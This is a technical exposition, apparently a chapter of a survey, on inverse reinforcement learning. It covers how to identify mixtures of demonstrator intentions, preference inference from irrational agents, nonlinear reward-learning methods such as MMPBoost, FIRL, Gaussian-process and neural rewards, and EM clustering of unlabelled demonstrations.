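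Saravanan and colleagues show that no test can reliably beat a coin flip at telling two such models apart when each person gives only one anonymous answer. Even repeated answers from the same person cannot distinguish people with noisy preferences from people who have no preference and answer at random because the form requires an answer. To distinguish these two groups, the form has to let people abstain.

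The number of repeats needed depends on how much behaviour differs between the intentions. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, twenty demonstrators with two visits each would typically favour the two-intention model by a factor of about 80. With 0.6 and 0.4, equally strong evidence would take about 5,500 demonstrators.

A ranking also supplies several related choices from one person. In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) consider a robot that learns from unidentified users where to put a banana. Some users care about keeping fruit together and others about free space. Comparisons of two trajectories at a time can fail to separate such users. The paper builds on an earlier theorem to show that rankings of six trajectories are generally enough to identify two reward functions, and rankings of eight are generally enough for up to six.

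### One reward over whole histories

The correlation between visits rules out a single reward only if that reward must ignore the past. Let h be the history, meaning all states and actions so far, including the current state s. Under the mixture, the probability of the next action is

P(a | h) = Σ_k P(k | h) π_k(a | s),

where P(k | h) is the responsibility of intention k given the history. These probabilities are again all positive. Now treat each history as a state in its own right. The single-reward theorem, in its version for episodes of fixed length, applies to this enlarged process, and the reward r(h, a) = log P(a | h) makes the whole pattern of behaviour soft-optimal. One demonstrator with this reward produces every possible demonstration with the same probability as the mixture does, so no amount of data can separate the two.

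This limit follows from the single-reward theorem, with histories in place of states. It assumes the transition probabilities are the same under every intention.

In the two-visit example, a demonstrator who went left the first time goes left again with probability 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82. A single demonstrator who starts indifferent and then gets a bonus of 1.52 for repeating the last move produces the same two-visit frequencies. A third visit separates this simple habit from the mixture. After "left, right", the probability of "left" is 0.18 under the habit but 0.5 under the mixture, because one choice each way leaves both intentions equally likely.

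To keep matching the mixture, the single reward has to depend on how many times the demonstrator has gone left and right. Over ten visits, it needs separate rewards for 55 combinations of these counts, whereas the mixture needs only three numbers: two probabilities and the share of each intention. An analyst who prefers the mixture assumes that a few persistent intentions are more plausible than a complicated preference for certain sequences. The persistence of the intentions matters as much as their small number, because if demonstrators drew a new intention before every visit, "left, left" would have a probability of 0.25, just as under the indifferent reward.

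An experiment can test particular alternatives. Suppose a closed road forces every driver left on the first visit. If the drivers are a mixture with different rewards, the forced move gives no information about any driver's reward, so half of them go left the next time. If they instead share one reward for habit, and forced moves also strengthen the habit, 82 percent go left. A reward that treats forced and free moves differently could fit either result, so interpreting the experiment still requires assumptions.

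### What makes a mixture recoverable

From here on, we assume that there are a few intentions, that each one lasts for a whole demonstration, and that rewards depend on the current state and action. Two visits are enough to show that the example involves more than one intention, but not to recover the intentions. If 40 percent of demonstrators go left with probability 0.99 and 60 percent with probability 0.17, the two-visit frequencies are the same, up to rounding, as for the equal split between 0.9 and 0.1. The two groups differ on three visits, where "left, left, left" has a probability of 0.391 in the new group and 0.365 in the original one.

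*On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Scott, 2015) proves that a mixture of m hidden components, with no assumptions about their form, can always be recovered from groups of 2m − 1 independent draws, where each group comes from a single component. Some mixtures cannot be recovered from groups of 2m − 2. Two intentions would therefore need three visits, and five would need nine. *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher, 2022) proves that three draws per group suffice for any number of components if the components are linearly independent, meaning that no component's probabilities are a weighted sum of the others'. Linear independence requires at least as many possible outcomes as components, so five intentions could not meet the condition in a state with only two actions.

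Real demonstrations rarely consist of independent visits to one state, because each move affects where the demonstrator goes next. Economists have studied this version of the problem using records of people's successive choices. *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2009) shows that three periods are enough to identify the model in a simple case where the hidden types share the same transitions and respond differently enough to changes in observed conditions. They needed six periods when past choices affect later ones.

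Higgins and Jochmans (2023), in *Identification Of Mixtures Of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, reduce this to four consecutive observations. For demonstrations, an observation would be a state together with the action taken there. Their main condition is that, from any given observation, the types' distributions over the next one are linearly independent. They also require that the types differ in how they return to each observation, and that every type can move between one reference observation and all the others. The links to the reference observation help match types across states. An analysis of one state at a time could find two types in each state without showing which type in one state corresponds to which in another. Higgins and Jochmans argue that the earlier six-period result leaves this gap. Under their main condition, the number of types equals the rank of a matrix of observed frequencies.

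Data cannot determine how to number the intentions, because swapping their labels, along with their shares and rewards, changes nothing observable. Anyone comparing two analyses of the same data therefore has to match the intentions by behaviour first. Each intention also has its own shaping ambiguity. With two intentions on the nine-square grid, even perfect knowledge of both policies leaves 18 free numbers in the rewards.

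The problem is much easier if the data record which task each demonstrator was given, because the analyst can then fit one reward per task. A person's identity is a less reliable label than the task. Myers and colleagues note that a usually timid driver may drive aggressively when in a hurry. Fitting a separate reward to each person also uses the data inefficiently when many people share an intention.

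### Sorting unlabelled demonstrations

The results on identifiability assume that the observer knows the exact frequencies. *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs* (Kausik, Tan and Tewari, 2022) gives a method with guarantees for finite data. Each demonstration comes from one of K hidden Markov decision processes, and the observer knows K but not the transition probabilities, the policies or the labels.

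A short demonstration gives only a noisy estimate of its transition probabilities, so the method first pools information across demonstrations. It cuts each one into quarters and uses the second and fourth, which are far enough apart to be nearly independent. For each state-action pair, it estimates the next-state probabilities in both quarters, takes the outer product of the two estimates, and averages these matrices over all demonstrations. With enough data, the top K eigenvectors of the average span the K true next-state distributions. Projecting each demonstration's estimates onto this small space removes most of the noise.

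The method then measures the distance between each pair of demonstrations in the projected space, links the pairs whose distance is below a threshold, and clusters the resulting network. An optional step refines the clusters by expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating the probability that each demonstration belongs to each cluster and re-estimating the models. Finally, the method estimates each cluster's transition probabilities and uses them to classify the remaining demonstrations.

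To guarantee that the method labels every demonstration correctly with high probability, the number of demonstrations must be proportional to K² times the number of states, and their length to K^1.5 times the mixing time, ignoring logarithms and constants. The mixing time is roughly how long it takes before a process's state no longer depends on where it started. Any two hidden processes must also have a state-action pair that both visit often enough and for which their next-state distributions differ by at least Δ. Halving Δ multiplies the required number of demonstrations by 256 and their length by 64, although Kausik and colleagues call these bounds conservative.

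The test used 1,000 demonstrations from two versions of an eight-by-eight gridworld, one normal and one whose transitions tended to push the agent towards the worst neighbouring square. The method labelled 96.6 percent of the demonstrations correctly on average, compared with 73.2 percent for EM from random starting points. Clustering improved sharply once demonstrations were 60 to 70 steps long, nearly three times the mixing time.

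Both versions used the same behaviour policy and differed only in their dynamics. With several intentions in one environment, the dynamics are the same but the policies differ, so the difference Δ would be zero. The method has an optional second distance, based on how often each demonstration visits each state-action pair, but neither the guarantee nor this test covers it. One remedy is to treat each state-action pair as a single state of a Markov chain, which the method also handles. A difference in policy then becomes a difference in transitions, but the number of demonstrations has to grow with the number of state-action pairs.

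The method recovers labels and dynamics but not rewards, so inferring a reward for each cluster is a further step. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone and Oliehoek, 2026) also groups demonstrations by similar behaviour before learning a reward for each group. However, clusters of behaviour do not always match clusters of intentions. In the three-by-three gridworld, walkers from the bottom left and bottom right corners go in opposite directions to reach the same top middle square.

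### Preferences, mistakes and simplicity

So far the soft-optimal model has determined what counts as a mistake. Without it, an analyst could also attribute unusual behaviour to a systematic error. A driver who keeps taking the slow route may like it or misjudge how long it takes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is the rule that turns the reward into a policy. If the planner can be anything, every reward fits every policy. For any policy a machine follows on the person's behalf, some reward that fits the person's behaviour gives that policy at least half of the worst possible loss.

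The obvious solution is to choose the simplest pair of planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair, and argue that three useless pairs are always close to the minimum:

- a planner that ignores the reward and always follows the observed policy, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that maximises the immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for the observed action in each state and 0 for any other
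- a planner that minimises the immediate reward, with the negative of that same reward.

A program can build each of these pairs from the policy with a few extra instructions. Any other pair that fits must also contain enough information to produce the policy, so it cannot be much shorter. The reward log P(a | h), which reproduced the mixture, is like the second pair because it copies the behaviour into the reward.

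Reversing both parts of the correct pair causes a worse problem. A person who competently pursues a reward behaves just like one who competently works against the opposite reward. The two descriptions differ by only a few symbols, but a machine that used the wrong one to help the person would do harm.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct pair is much longer than the shortest one, because it must specify every human bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. This part of the argument is weaker, because the complexity of the correct pair is no evidence that something shorter would produce the same behaviour. People's goals and ways of planning may well be the shortest explanation of what they do, in which case the useless pairs would be slightly longer. The conjecture also seems to prove too much, since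 a similar argument would stop physicists from using simplicity to separate the laws of nature from the initial conditions. But even if the correct pair is the shortest, its reversed version is only a few symbols longer, and such a small margin depends on the choice of programming language.

Another reply is that people also talk about their mistakes, for example when they say they should have exercised. Such statements help only if the analyst assumes something about when people are honest and know their own minds. This is consistent with the paper's conclusion that the inference needs assumptions about rationality that behaviour alone cannot supply. These assumptions can be useful without being perfect. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which a wrong model of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, and the errors shrank as the model improved.

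Simplicity is more useful once the analyst has fixed a model of behaviour. Under the soft-optimal model, the reversed reward predicts the opposite behaviour, so the analyst can rule it out from the data and needs simplicity only to choose between explanations such as two intentions and 55 history-dependent rewards. But if the model is wrong, a bias that everyone shares will appear as part of the reward, and one that only some people have may look like a second intention.

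### Choosing a structure from how the data were collected

If each demonstration is anonymous and contains a single choice, the analyst cannot tell from the data whether there is one intention or several. The analyst can still describe the pooled policy, and can collect repeated choices from a small sample of people, as Saravanan and colleagues propose. If the demonstrations are longer or labelled, the analyst can check the possible explanations in the following order, which starts with the simpler ones.

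1. **Add missing variables to the state.** The demonstrators may have responded to something that the recorded state leaves out, such as thirst or time pressure. If including it removes the correlation between choices in the same state, one reward is enough. That reward may still have to be nonlinear.

2. **Check for different discount factors.** *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies experts who share a reward but plan over different horizons. Such experts can behave differently enough to look like two intentions, as in the two-state environment. Fitting a separate reward to each group would waste the contrast that identifies their common reward.

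3. **Compare people with themselves.** If the data include identities, check whether different people disagree more often than one person does across repeated choices in the same state. If they do, lasting differences between people are likely. If people also vary between their own demonstrations but are consistent within each one, the intention belongs to the demonstration.

4. **Look at the time between choices.** With one intention per demonstration, the correlation between choices in the same state stays the same however far apart they are. With changing intentions, it fades. If the two intentions in the example swapped with probability 0.1 at each step, the covariance of 0.64 would fall to 0.21 after five steps and 0.07 after ten. This calls for a model such as the *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026), which assigns an intention to each step and can use any information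 recorded at that step to do so.

5. **List the objectives that everyone can name.** If the demonstrators were all balancing known quantities, such as speed and safety, measure each one separately and look for the rule that trades them off. Hidden intentions are then needed only if groups of people use different rules.

6. **Ask what the demonstrators could remember.** A gambler's winnings or a delivery driver's completed stops may change the value of the next outcome. If so, add that particular summary of the past to the state. A reward over complete histories would fit any set of demonstrations, so a good fit would not support it.

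## Fitting a reward that is nonlinear in the features

Suppose all the demonstrations share one reward and the analyst knows the relevant features, but the reward is not a weighted sum of them. In the three-by-three gridworld, the walker got +1 near both landmarks, −1 near A alone and 0 elsewhere, and adding one feature was enough to make the reward linear. Larger problems have too many candidate features to try. Some methods search for useful combinations of features, and others fit a flexible function that does not need such combinations.

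Most of these methods correct the reward by comparing observed with predicted behaviour. Under the soft-optimal model, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to one state's reward is the demonstrators' discounted number of visits to that state minus the number the model predicts under the current reward. For example, with both weights at 1 and one move left, the model sends only 47 percent of walkers up from the centre square and 19 percent each to the left and right. If every demonstrator goes up, the correction, ignoring the discount, is +0.53 for the top middle square and −0.19 for each of the squares on the left and right.

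A linear reward cannot make these corrections separately. The derivative for w_A is the sum of the errors on all squares near A, 0.53 − 0.19 = 0.34, so w_A goes up. This also raises the reward of the square on the left, when that reward should fall. A nonlinear reward can rise where both features are 1 and fall where only one is. It also needs a rule for feature values that no path has reached, and much of the difference between the methods is in that rule.

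### Constructing features

Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues (2007), in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, add new features one at a time. Their method, MMPBoost, works with costs, which are negative rewards, and repeats five steps:

1. Fit a weighted sum of the current features and compute the cost of every state.
2. Plan the cheapest path.
3. Label the feature values along the planned path +1 (raise the cost) and those along the demonstrated path −1 (lower it).
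4. Train a classifier or a small regression tree to predict the labels from the original features.
5. Apply it to every state and add the result as a new feature.

In the gridworld, a walker who starts at the bottom left goes through the bottom middle and the centre, while the best path under the linear reward follows the left edge, past A. The two paths share their first and last squares, so the labels there cancel. A tree that splits on f_A and then on f_B will lower the reward near A alone, which adds the interaction missing from the linear reward. Neither path goes near B alone, so there is no evidence about the squares there, and the tree gives them the same correction as the squares near neither landmark.

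During planning, MMPBoost also lowers the cost of every state off the demonstrated path. The demonstrated path must then have a lower learned cost than every other path by a margin, which makes the result less sensitive to small errors.

Ratliff and colleagues tested MMPBoost on paths that people had drawn on aerial photographs. The only features were the grey levels of the image and of blurred copies of it. The best linear cost was nearly uniform, so the planner drew straight lines. MMPBoost came much closer to the human paths on a new photograph, and the first feature it constructed mostly detected roads. In a second test, a person drove a robot off-road for several kilometres. After a few rounds, MMPBoost matched the driver's paths better than a cost function that engineers had tuned over weeks of field testing, even though it started with the engineers' features.

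A later method, LEARCH, adds the corrections to the logarithm of the cost instead of the cost itself. According to *Learning to Search* (Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, 2009), this keeps costs positive, as many planners require, and lets them span a much wider range, as they should if a cliff is thousands of times worse than a road. On one aerial photograph, the exponential of a weighted sum reproduced the expert's behaviour where the weighted sum itself had failed. This cost function is nonlinear but has no more parameters than a linear one, so trying it first takes little extra work.

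They are similarly cautious about complexity, and suggest making linear corrections until progress stops, then adding the output of one nonlinear regression as a new feature and going back to linear corrections. The number of rounds limits how complicated the cost function can become, so stopping early works as a penalty on complexity.

They also describe a failure caused by the demonstrators. Suppose someone walks around an obstacle in an unnecessarily wide arc across uniform grass. As long as grass has a positive cost, this longer path never has the lowest total cost, so every round lowers the cost of grass further, which can spoil the fit to other people's paths. To correct this, they scale the visit counts of the demonstrated and planned paths to the same size, so that a difference in length alone no longer changes the cost.

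**Irrelevant features.** MMPBoost cannot ignore irrelevant features. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) proposed FIRL, which can ignore them. FIRL alternates between assigning each state a reward so that the demonstrations are optimal and fitting a regression tree to those rewards. Each leaf of the tree is a conjunction, such as "near A and not near B", and becomes a feature in the next round.

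Levine and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated highway, where the expert drove fast except in the right lane and averaged a speed of 2.41. FIRL's driver averaged 2.31. MMPBoost's driver averaged 1.07, no better than the linear method's. When they started MMPBoost with a single feature they knew was relevant, its driver averaged exactly 2.41 but still sometimes sped in the right lane, so matching the expert's average speed was weak evidence that the reward was right. They attribute the difference between the methods to MMPBoost training its classifiers only on the demonstrated and planned paths, while FIRL fits a reward to the whole state space.

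FIRL assumes that the demonstrator never makes mistakes, so it can add leaves to explain them. Choi and Kim (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow for mistakes and use the Indian buffet process as a prior on the conjunctions. This prior does not fix the number of conjunctions in advance. It assigns the given yes-or-no features one at a time. The m-th feature is added to each existing conjunction with probability k/m, where k is the number of earlier features in that conjunction, and then to a random number of new conjunctions, α/m on average. A small α therefore favours a few conjunctions. A sampling algorithm proposes changes to the conjunctions and their weights, and tends to keep those that make the demonstrations more probable.

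Choi and Kim tested this on objectworld, the 32-by-32 grid with coloured objects. Their version gave a reward of 1 near colours 1 and 2 together, −2 near colour 1 without colour 2, and 0 elsewhere. FIRL produced 21 features, and their method produced four:

| Weight | Feature |
| --- | --- |
| 8.61 | near colour 1 and near colour 2 |
| −11.53 | near colour 1, not near colour 2 |
| −7.29 | near colour 1, not near colour 2, within nine squares of colour 3 |
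| 0.51 | not within nine squares of colour 3 |

The first two features are correct. The last two depend on colour 3, which has no effect on the true reward, so they are a result of overfitting. An analyst who can read the features might notice this and delete them.

They also predicted the routes of San Francisco taxi drivers from 500 recorded trips. Their method predicted 48.7 percent of the distance correctly (standard error 0.7 points), compared with 46.9 percent (standard error 0.9 points) for the better of two linear methods and 32.9 percent for the shortest path. Conjunctions therefore added little here to a linear reward on features such as road type, speed limit and turn angle.

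### A Gaussian process over rewards

Conjunctions give rewards that jump between constant values. Levine and colleagues (2011) instead use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. A kernel specifies how strongly the function's values at any two points vary together.

The method chooses a limited set of **inducing points** in feature space and treats their rewards, u, as the unknowns. Levine and colleagues used the feature values of all the states in the demonstrations, plus those of some random states.

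**The kernel.** For two points x and x′ with features indexed by j,

k(x, x′) = β exp(−½ Σ_j λ_j (x_j − x′_j)²).

Here β is the overall variance of the reward and λ_j is the relevance of feature j. If λ_A is 4, the rewards of two squares that differ only in f_A have a correlation of 0.14, so those rewards can be very different. If λ_A is 0.01, the correlation is 0.995 and f_A hardly affects the reward. The method learns these relevances from the demonstrations.

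**Filling in the other states.** Given u and the kernel, the most likely reward in every state is

r = K_ru K_uu⁻¹ u,

where K_uu contains the kernel values between inducing points and K_ru those between all states and the inducing points. Strictly, the method should average over all the rewards that could lie between the inducing points, but this has no closed form, so it uses only the most likely one.

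**The joint likelihood.** The method then chooses u, β and the λ's to maximise

log P(D | r) − ½ uᵀK_uu⁻¹u − ½ log |K_uu| + log P(β, λ).

The first term is the log-likelihood of the demonstrations under the soft-optimal model. The second penalises rewards that differ where the kernel predicts similar values, and the third penalises kernels that would allow almost any reward. An extra feature becomes relevant only if it explains enough of the behaviour to make up for these penalties.

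The gridworld shows what the method does where it has no data. Suppose it has learned the rewards 0 near neither landmark, −1 near A alone and 1 near both, and that β and both λ's are 1. Its prediction for squares near B alone is

0.61 × 0 − 0.37 × (−1) + 0.61 × 1 = 0.97,

although the true reward there is 0. The Gaussian process also gives a standard deviation for this prediction, 0.63, which is a useful warning. Levine and colleagues used only the prediction, but they suggest that a cautious policy could avoid states with high variance, or that the program could ask for more demonstrations there.

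**The prior against degenerate kernels.** Without the prior (the last term), the method could get an unlimited score by making every reward zero. As the λ's shrink, the inducing points become perfectly correlated, |K_uu| goes to zero, and the third term, −½ log |K_uu|, goes to infinity. The prior includes −½ tr(K_uu⁻²), which falls much faster than the third term rises as the correlations become near-perfect. With two inducing points, β = 1 and a correlation of 0.999, the third term adds 3.1 and the prior subtracts about 500,000. The prior also includes −Σ_j log(λ_j + 1), which favours kernels with few relevant features.

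Each step of the search inverts K_uu, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of inducing points. With 100 points instead of all 1,024 squares of objectworld, the inversion is about a thousand times faster. The search can also get stuck in a local optimum, especially with the kernel that Levine and colleagues used for continuous features, which uses S-shaped curves to allow sharp changes in reward. They restarted the search from several random points to make this less likely.

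In their objectworld test, each move had a 30 percent chance of going in a random direction. They gave the methods between 4 and 128 demonstrations of eight steps each and also scored the learned rewards on four new grids. The Gaussian process needed only 16 demonstrations to match the true reward. With 32, it still matched the true reward as the number of colours rose from 2 to 12, which added only irrelevant features. FIRL did worse even though it can represent the reward, probably because of the mistakes in the demonstrations. Linear methods fell further behind when the features were continuous distances, because the reward is even less linear in those features.

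They also collected demonstrations from people for the highway task with police vehicles. The method did about as well with these as with simulated demonstrations, so the soft-optimal model seems to have described human mistakes in this task reasonably well.

Two other papers vary the approach. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (Qiao and Beling, 2012) represents the demonstrations as graphs of preferences between actions and poses the problem in a convex form, which avoids local optima. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) stacks several Gaussian processes, so that the first layers learn new features and the last one learns the reward. It reports better results than earlier methods on objectworld and the highway.

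### Neural network rewards

A neural network can also learn its own features. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, feed the features of each state into a network with parameters θ, which outputs the reward. The derivative of the log-likelihood is

Σ_s (observed visits to s − predicted visits to s) × ∂r(s)/∂θ.

In each round, the algorithm computes the reward of every state, solves for the soft-optimal policy, and follows that policy forward to get the predicted visits. It then sends the differences between the demonstrated and predicted visits back through the network as an error signal. If the network is just a single linear output, this is the classic linear method. The predicted visits can be exact only if the analyst knows the transition probabilities and the state space is small enough to solve again in every round.

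On objectworld, the network needed more demonstrations than the Gaussian process to do equally well, and it overfitted slightly more as irrelevant colours were added. It did better than the Gaussian process on a new test, binaryworld, where every square is red or blue and the features are the colours of the nine squares in a three-by-three neighbourhood. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise.

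A Gaussian process with the kernel above is poorly suited to this problem, because changing the colour of one square can turn a positive reward into a negative one, while the kernel gives similar rewards to neighbourhoods that differ in one square. The Gaussian process got some familiar neighbourhoods right but was inaccurate on new ones. Conjunctions also do badly, because 126 of the 512 possible neighbourhoods have exactly four blue squares and no short conjunction describes them. The network could learn something close to a count, but a linear method would also have succeeded if it had been given the features "exactly four blue" and "exactly five blue".

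Wulfmeier and colleagues also gave a larger network the raw map instead of prepared features such as distances. It approached the same performance but needed more demonstrations.

### Unknown transition probabilities

A robot arm has too many possible states to list, and nobody can write down exactly how a cup of almonds will move. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) therefore estimates the predicted behaviour from samples. It gives each path τ a probability of exp(−c(τ)) / Z, where c(τ) is the path's total cost and Z is the sum of exp(−c) over all possible paths. To estimate Z, the robot tries some paths, and each is weighted by exp(−c(τ)) / q(τ), where q(τ) is how likely the robot was to try it. The derivative is again a difference, here between the demonstrations and the weighted samples.

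Random paths almost always have a high cost, so they are of little use for estimating Z. The method therefore alternates between updating the cost and improving the robot's policy under that cost, which moves the samples towards low-cost paths. Finn and colleagues add two penalties to limit overfitting. One penalizes sudden changes in the slope of the cost over time, and the other penalizes increases in the cost during a demonstration, on the assumption that the demonstrator makes steady progress.

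With 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task, a robot learned to place a dish in a rack every time, while an earlier sampling method never succeeded. The robot also learned to pour almonds into a cup, using features that a separate network had extracted from camera images. It succeeded in 84.7 percent of pouring attempts with a neural network cost, and in none with a simpler cost that had no hidden layers.

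The robot reached the 84.7 percent success rate by continuing to learn the cost and the policy together for each new cup position. When it kept the learned cost fixed and trained a new policy on it, the success rate was 34 percent. The cost was accurate only near the paths that the robot had sampled while learning. Finn and colleagues suggest keeping the policy and discarding the cost in such cases. That is enough if the aim is to pour almonds, but not if the aim is to find out what the demonstrator wanted.

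**Separating reward from shaping.** Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a classifier to tell the demonstrator's steps from those of a learned policy π. The classifier has a fixed form,

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)),

where D is the estimated probability that the demonstrator took the step. The method alternates between training f to improve the classification and training π to look more like the demonstrator. When the two policies match, the classifier can do no better than D = ½ everywhere, and so f(s, a) = log π(a | s). This is the plain reward from the two-state environment, which only restates the behaviour and can fail in the funnel.

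Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward and a shaping term:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function h can absorb the shaping because g depends only on the state. They prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward also depends only on the state, the transitions are deterministic, and all states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. As in the checkerboard example, the walker meets this last condition if it can stay put, but not if it has to move at every step. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also starts from this result for state-only rewards.

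The proof assumes that training reaches the optimum, so the method also needs to be tested in experiments. In a maze whose wall moved after training, only the version with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The other versions had learned to reward the old path, which was now blocked. In a harder test, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A new policy trained on the state-only reward scored 130, compared with −59 for a policy copied from the original ant and 316 for a policy trained on the true reward, so the learned reward transferred only in part.

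Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can also lower performance in the original environment. On a running task with a simulated "half-cheetah", the state-only version scored 892, while the version whose reward could also depend on actions scored 1,840, slightly above the expert.

### Data, dynamics and computing

| Method | Knowledge of the environment | Work in each round | Demonstrations in one reported test |
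| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMPBoost | a map and a planner | plan one path per demonstration, train a classifier | 301 short drives |
| Conjunctions with a prior | transition probabilities | find the best policy for each proposed change | 50 on objectworld |
| Gaussian process | transition probabilities | find the soft-optimal policy, invert a matrix | 16 on objectworld |
| Maximum entropy deep method | transition probabilities | find the soft-optimal policy, update a network | 128 on binaryworld |
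| Guided cost learning | a robot or simulator to try paths on | collect samples, improve the policy, update the cost | 25 to 30 per robot task |
| Adversarial method | a robot or simulator to try paths on | collect samples, train a classifier, improve the policy | 50 on simulated running tasks |

All six methods find a new plan or policy each time the reward changes, and this is usually the slowest part. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, from 2025, avoids it. Any good classifier can estimate π from the recorded choices. Under the normalisation that sets the average reward under a reference policy ν to zero in every state, the formula for the rewards behind one policy then gives

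v(s) = Σ_a ν(a | s) (−log π(a | s) + γE[v(s′)]).

Repeated regression on the recorded next states solves this equation. In the two-state environment, with "switch" as the reference action, log π(switch) is −1.61, so v = 1.61 + 0.5v, which gives v = 3.22 in both states. The reward for staying is then −0.22 + 3.22 − 1.61 = 1.39, as before.

The classifier and the regression can both be neural networks, so the reward can be as nonlinear as necessary. The method needs neither a simulator nor the transition probabilities. Its weak points are the log-probabilities of rare actions and the assumption about the reference policy.

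### When a linear reward is still better

Overfitting may not be visible in the environment where the demonstrations were given. The pouring robot's cost function looked adequate until it was used to train a new policy, and the linear rewards on the police highway did badly mainly on new roads. A comparison of linear and nonlinear rewards therefore needs some demonstrations that neither method has used, preferably from an environment that is also new to both. Another easy check is to add a few features that cannot matter, since a method that gives them weight is probably fitting noise elsewhere too.

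A linear reward is a good choice if people who know the task have already supplied the important combinations of features, as with the taxi drivers. It is also easier to inspect and correct than a neural reward. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) makes this argument and proposes selecting the relevant features automatically. A linear reward can also represent a quadratic cost if its features include the squares and products of the inputs.

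With few demonstrations, the choice between a Gaussian process and a neural network depends on what the analyst believes about the reward. A Gaussian process suits rewards that change smoothly and depend on a few features. A neural network can represent less regular rewards but generally needs more data. More data does not remove the ambiguity from reward shaping or the confusion from pooling demonstrators with different goals.

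## Grouping demonstrations when the number of intentions is known

Suppose a data set mixes demonstrations from drivers with K different intentions, and no label records which intention each drive served. If the analyst knew the labels, they could solve K separate problems with one reward each, and if they knew the K rewards, they could label each drive with the reward that makes it most probable. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, start with a guess at the rewards, then use expectation-maximisation (EM) to improve the labels and rewards in turn. They assume that each demonstration serves one intention throughout.

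### Alternating between labels and rewards

Let ρ_k be the share of demonstrations with intention k, and r_k its reward. The probability of demonstration ξ_i under that intention, P(ξ_i | r_k), is the product of its action probabilities. The transition probabilities also affect how likely the whole sequence is, but they are the same under every intention and cancel out. The log-likelihood of the data is

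Σ_i log Σ_k ρ_k P(ξ_i | r_k).

The sum inside the logarithm makes this hard to maximise, because it ties all K rewards together. But the logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms. So for any nonnegative numbers z_ik that add up to 1 over the intentions,

log Σ_k ρ_k P(ξ_i | r_k) ≥ Σ_k z_ik log [ρ_k P(ξ_i | r_k) / z_ik].

**The E step** picks the z_ik that make the two sides equal:

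z_ik = ρ_k P(ξ_i | r_k) / Σ_j ρ_j P(ξ_i | r_j).

This is Bayes' rule, and z_ik is the responsibility of intention k for demonstration i.

**The M step** holds the responsibilities fixed and maximises the right-hand side, which splits into separate problems. The best ρ_k is the average of z_ik over all demonstrations. The best r_k maximises Σ_i z_ik log P(ξ_i | r_k), which is the usual log-likelihood for a single reward with each demonstration weighted by its responsibility.

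Since each step raises the bound or leaves it alone, the likelihood of the data never falls.

Suppose the actions in a three-step demonstration have probabilities 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 under intention A, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 under intention B. The products are 0.21 and 0.03. If the intentions are equally common, A's responsibility is 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.03) = 0.875, so the demonstration has weight 0.875 when refitting A's reward and 0.125 when refitting B's. The third step has no effect because both intentions give it the same probability. If only one demonstration in ten had intention A, A's responsibility would drop to 0.44. If the intentions were equally common but the demonstration repeated the same three steps, A's responsibility would rise to 0.98. Long demonstrations therefore usually end up almost entirely in one group.

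Half of the pooled drivers from earlier choose the fast option nine times in ten, and the other half choose it one time in ten. Suppose the first guess is that drivers with intention A choose fast with probability 0.6 and those with intention B with probability 0.4. A record of nine fast choices and one slow one is then 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as probable under A as under B, which gives A a responsibility of 0.96 for that driver. In the first round, refitting A on the weighted demonstrations moves its probability of choosing fast from 0.6 to 0.87, and the next round brings it to 0.90.

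For the M step, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues use maximum likelihood inverse reinforcement learning, which fits a linear reward by gradient ascent on the weighted log-likelihood. Their model of behaviour differs slightly from the soft-optimal one in that the value of a state is an average of its action values, weighted in proportion to exp(βQ) with β = 0.5, rather than their log-sum-exp. They left open whether repeated substitution converges for tasks that never end, and stopped after 100 iterations.

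The M step can use any method that accepts weighted demonstrations, including the nonlinear ones. But if that method maximises something other than the likelihood, each round is no longer guaranteed to improve the fit.

### Puddles and driving styles

In the first test with several intentions, an agent crosses a five-by-five grid with puddles in the middle. Five of the twelve demonstrations came from an expert who avoids the puddles and seven from one who ignores them. After one round, EM gave a path around the puddles a high probability of belonging to the first expert and a path through them a very low one. A third path, produced by the second expert, got a probability of 0.3, which is reasonable for a path that either expert might have taken. EM was run with K set to 5 instead of 2 and returned two distinct policies and three copies. Too large a K was harmless here, though someone had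 to compare the five groups to see that only two differed.

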